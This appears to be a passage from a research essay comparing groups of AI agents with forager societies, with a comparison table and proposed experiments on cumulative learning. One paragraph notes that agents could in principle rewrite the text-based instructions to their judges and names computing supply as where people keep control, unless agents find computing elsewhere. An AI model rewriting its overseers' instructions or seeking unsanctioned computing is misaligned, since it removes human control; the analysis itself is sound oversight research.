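The experiments suggest that AI agents at work often miss or ignore what other agents have found, which makes them more like foragers than they would be if they copied each other perfectly. The comparison is weaker in other respects.

| | Foragers | AI instances | Does the comparison hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | Learners usually lose part of a skill | New instances start with all the model's training, but later lessons pass imperfectly | Only for what instances learn while working |
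| Distance | News travels as fast as people walk | Messages take seconds, but instances can read only so much | Partly, since attention becomes the limit |
| Variety | Groups can develop separate traditions | Copies start out alike and differ through their prompts, tools and experience | Weakly |
| Reproduction | Raising a new adult takes many years | A developer can start a copy in minutes if it has enough computers | No |
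| Shared failure | Disease or bad weather can strike several bands at once | A fault in the weights affects every copy | Yes, but the risk is greater for AI |
| Dependence | Foragers feed themselves | Instances need electricity, chips and people to maintain them | No |

The insurance view applies poorly to AI, because an instance cannot rely on a copy with the same fault. Spreading copies across several data centers protects them from a local power cut but not from an error in their shared weights.

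People can control AI agents through the human infrastructure the agents depend on. In Asaria and colleagues' system, the calls for proposals, the choice of laboratories and the instructions to the judges are all text, so agents could in principle rewrite them. The agents could not increase the amount of computing available, so Asaria and colleagues see the supply of computing as the natural place for people to keep control. This works only if agents cannot get computing elsewhere.

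The strongest reason to expect AI groups to overtake human ones is that AI agents can be copied quickly. A group of 30,000 copies might have only the judgment of 10 independent experts, but with enough equipment it could run 30,000 different experiments at once.

### Measurements that would settle the claim

None of these experiments gave a group of people the same task as the agents, so they cannot show whether people or agents would learn faster. A direct test would give teams of people, groups of AI agents and mixed teams the same open problem for several months. Independent judges would need a way to verify progress. Researchers should report computing power, cost and elapsed time separately, because a group could be much faster than people while using far more resources.

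Researchers would also need to separate the benefit of contact from the benefit of making more attempts, as in the experiments with larger groups of students. They could run 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 instances, with and without a shared record, and give every instance the same amount of computing. An advantage from sharing that kept growing with the number of instances would be good evidence for an AI collective brain. If unconnected groups did nearly as well as connected ones, most of the benefit of larger groups would come from extra attempts.

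Asaria and colleagues plan to compare their system with other ways of organizing agents that use the same amount of computing. They cite one small precedent, in which 16 agents with a review and reputation system produced better and more novel findings than independent agents on the same budget.

Researchers could test for cumulative culture by replacing all the instances with fresh copies after each round and giving the new copies only the shared record. If results improved for hundreds of rounds, later instances would be building on what earlier ones had learned. If results leveled off after a few dozen rounds, the group might only be collecting ideas that the model could already produce. In a second version, researchers could also retrain the model on the group's verified findings between rounds, to measure how much more the agents learn when the weights are updated too.

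Researchers should also measure, in the same groups, how strongly errors correlate and what share of new ideas are not duplicates. They should repeat these measurements with varied prompts, tools and models to find out which differences lead to more discoveries, and record how much of the checking and direction comes from people. The human teams would need access to the same published research and software as the agents. Otherwise, the agents could win because they had better information.
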